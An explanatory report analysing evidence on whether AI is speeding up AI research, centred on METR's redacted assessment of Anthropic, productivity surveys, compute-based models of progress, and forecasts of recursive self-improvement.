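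*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. METR started a second experiment with newer tools that August, but the results became unreliable. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably gained the most from it, so their absence would make the speed-up look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure time for developers who ran several agents at once.

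In METR's later pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Claude Opus 4.6. The pilot avoids the first of these problems because everyone had AI, but for the same reason it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. METR also measures the budget at which human research becomes cheaper than AI research. If that budget rises over time, agents are becoming the better value for larger projects.

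Anthropic's own staff report much bigger gains. In informal polls on Slack, users of its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May about an earlier Anthropic survey, over its sample size and how it framed its questions.

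Counting code avoids the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase still implies coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025. If an agent writes 300 lines where a person would have written 100, the count triples but no more work gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

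### Why ten times faster can mean 9%

Even a real tenfold speed-up on a task can have little effect on how fast capabilities grow. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times as fast but changes nothing else:

1. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70 hours for everything else and three for the code. Researchers are therefore 100/73, or 1.37, times as fast.
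2. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster coding doesn't provide any. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, software progress, meaning better ways of building and training AI, is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With the same computing power, software progress is 1.37^0.55, or 1.19, times as fast.
3. Capabilities also grow because companies train models with more computing power. If software normally provides half of the growth and training compute the other half, the overall rate is (1 + 1.19)/2, or 1.09, times what it was.

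So a tenfold speed-up in coding makes capabilities grow only 9% faster. The result depends mainly on how much of the researchers' work AI speeds up:

| Share of work that becomes ten times as fast | Speed of researchers | Speed of software progress | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
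| 100% | 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.3 times |

Automating the last tenth of the work of AI development speeds it up more than automating the first third, because as AI speeds up some tasks, the remaining ones soon take most of the researchers' time.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation in reverse, estimating how much faster people would have to work for capabilities to grow twice as fast. Software progress would have to be two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement then takes more work.

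This standard is very demanding because it requires everyone to think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually fall short of it, since ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. Greenblatt used the same standard in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and thought it very unlikely at the time that Anthropic's models were providing even a fourfold speed-up. In the calculation above, a fourfold speed-up would make capabilities grow about 1.6 times as fast.

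### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether capabilities are growing faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR investigated for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also saw internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers, the amount of code written and spending on agents. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

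METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. It compares the growth of the scores before and after October 2025:

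| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A rate 1.9 times the old one means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have in almost two. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one method of analysis. The lowest estimate from the other methods is 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

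METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a misleading baseline and 1.4 too low. The first explanation fits Naam's observation that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

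The timing of the increase is also uncertain. The three unreleased models in METR's data, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, are evidence against all of the increase coming from one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. But forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that such a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is real but smaller, and extending METR's line into 2027 would count the jump as part of the trend.

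The index also mainly covers tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. But METR points to signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and to evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### How much of it is due to AI

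METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is a share of the increase in the growth rate, not of all progress. If capabilities are growing at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and growth without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. If capabilities are growing at only 1.4 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.3 of the 0.4 increase.

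Part of the argument is that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the most obvious alternative because more computing power is the traditional reason for better models. METR saw the company's figures for training compute in many areas and says it is confident of this. Training compute may still have grown a great deal, and METR concludes only that its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change. Kaplan later disclosed that Claude models needed unexpectedly little training compute, which fits this finding.

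The interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but METR finds them hard to interpret. The acceleration began in late 2025, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role then, but that AI's share has grown since. Epoch AI linked an earlier acceleration across the industry to models trained to reason, which shows that a new training method can change the trend without AI doing the research.

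AI at Anthropic works mainly as an assistant. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". An assessor who looked only for autonomous AI researchers would therefore have missed most of the effect METR describes.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. thezvi reports that the full version was about 100 pages long. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

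Cotra says METR's main reasons for the 80% were redacted, so readers can examine the index but not those reasons. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even the full data had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

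Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence of the redactions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publicly explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

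The concern about helping others is reasonable, since a list of the methods that worked would help any competitor. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what readers learned about its progress. A second evaluator or a government agency with confidential access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the methods. thezvi suggests the US Congress should demand the full report.

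### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

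METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version corresponded to growth at 1.97 times the old rate. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording may have been literally correct, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

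METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The factor of two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Under the July 2026 version, dramatic acceleration means that capabilities are growing, or about to grow, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of research, not computing power or other inputs. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it might imminently meet this definition.

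Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the latest growth with growth from March 2024 to October 2025, and warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If growth was faster in an earlier period, the speed-up relative to that period would be less than twofold.

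### Money and computing power

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. This growth in inputs could reinforce itself even if AI did no research. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and staff, which in turn produce better models. Todd describes this loop in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold.

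Those figures also show how total revenue growth can accelerate without any company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards tenfold, even if each company's own rate stayed constant.

METR's finding on training compute does not rule out the economists' explanation, because companies also use computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power to test their ideas. Counting this extra computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%.

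Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of why. If labour and computing power both triple, software progress triples, with labour providing 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale and computing power 45%. If AI's labour accounts for only 55% of the part METR attributes to AI, its share falls from 80% to 44%.

Even with an incentive to buy more computing power, Anthropic may not have bought it in that proportion. And if it bought the extra power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still helped cause the whole increase. The two estimates therefore partly measure different things. METR's 80% may be a fair estimate of how much acceleration would disappear if Anthropic stopped using AI and cut its experiments to match. Tadepalli's figure is closer to how much would disappear if Anthropic stopped using AI but kept running as many experiments as its researchers could use.

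If experiments are a large part of the cause, a government could slow the loop by limiting the computing power that companies use for research, a policy Tadepalli favours. The limit would work less well if AI could keep finding improvements with few experiments.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own measurements showed no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, but the company attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

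AI wrote most of the company's production code at the time, which is further evidence that the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of the pace of progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If they had to wait for each other's reviews and decisions, as in most large companies, writing code faster would not have saved much time.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been speaking more loosely than the October report. Both statements could also be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company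 may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate, and AI would then be a major cause of progress that isn't speeding up.

OpenAI's index has been rising by 16.4 points a year. By comparison, dprkay puts the recent slope of Anthropic's index in METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. OpenAI's pace looks more like Anthropic's earlier pace. But each company chooses its own benchmarks, so a point may not mean quite the same on both indexes, and averaging over a long period can hide a recent change.

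Other evidence from OpenAI more strongly suggests acceleration. Its pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, and its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. Still, OpenAI describes the help its researchers get from AI as "jagged" and says people are a core part of the research. It also wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. The three companies' results are hard to compare without knowing how each built its index, so common definitions would help.

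### Forecasts from the evidence

The forecasts differ mainly in whether they assume that the acceleration will compound. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the company will make as much progress in the next 24 months as it would have made in four years at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate, the next two years' worth will take 12 months, the following two will take six months, and the two after that will take three. The total approaches 24 months, so progress would become infinitely fast within two years. That can't literally happen, but it shows how much a forecast depends on whether the acceleration compounds.

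Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Similarly, thezvi writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data on the automation of its research. On that extrapolation, Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, and research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its later target of an AI researcher by March 2028.

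METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

There are also good reasons to expect weaker compounding than the naive argument implies. In Greenblatt's formula, making every researcher twice as fast speeds up software progress by only 46% unless computing power for experiments grows as well. Companies can buy more computing power, but new data centres take time to build. Cotra herself argues that easy ideas run out, which means AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold the pace at double.

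Naam also doubts the forecasts because most of them start from benchmark scores, and in records of real research at OpenAI and Google, agents handle much shorter tasks than those scores suggest. This is a strong objection to the claim that agents will soon run research by themselves. It is a weaker objection to METR's finding, because most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI that assists people, and an assistant can save a lot of time without completing long tasks alone.

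Recent forecasts have also been too low. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Estimates based on Anthropic's data rose from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.9 times in METR's estimate, though part of that rise comes from the unreleased models.

Anthropic's index could show fairly soon which forecasts are more accurate. If the acceleration compounds, the index should rise by well over 29 points in the year to October 2027. If the pace changed only once and the change lasts, the rise would be about 29 points. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, or if the Mythos jump was an exception, the rise should fall back towards 15 points. For the comparison to work, Anthropic would have to keep adding harder benchmarks as its models solve the current ones, and publish the scores of its unreleased models.
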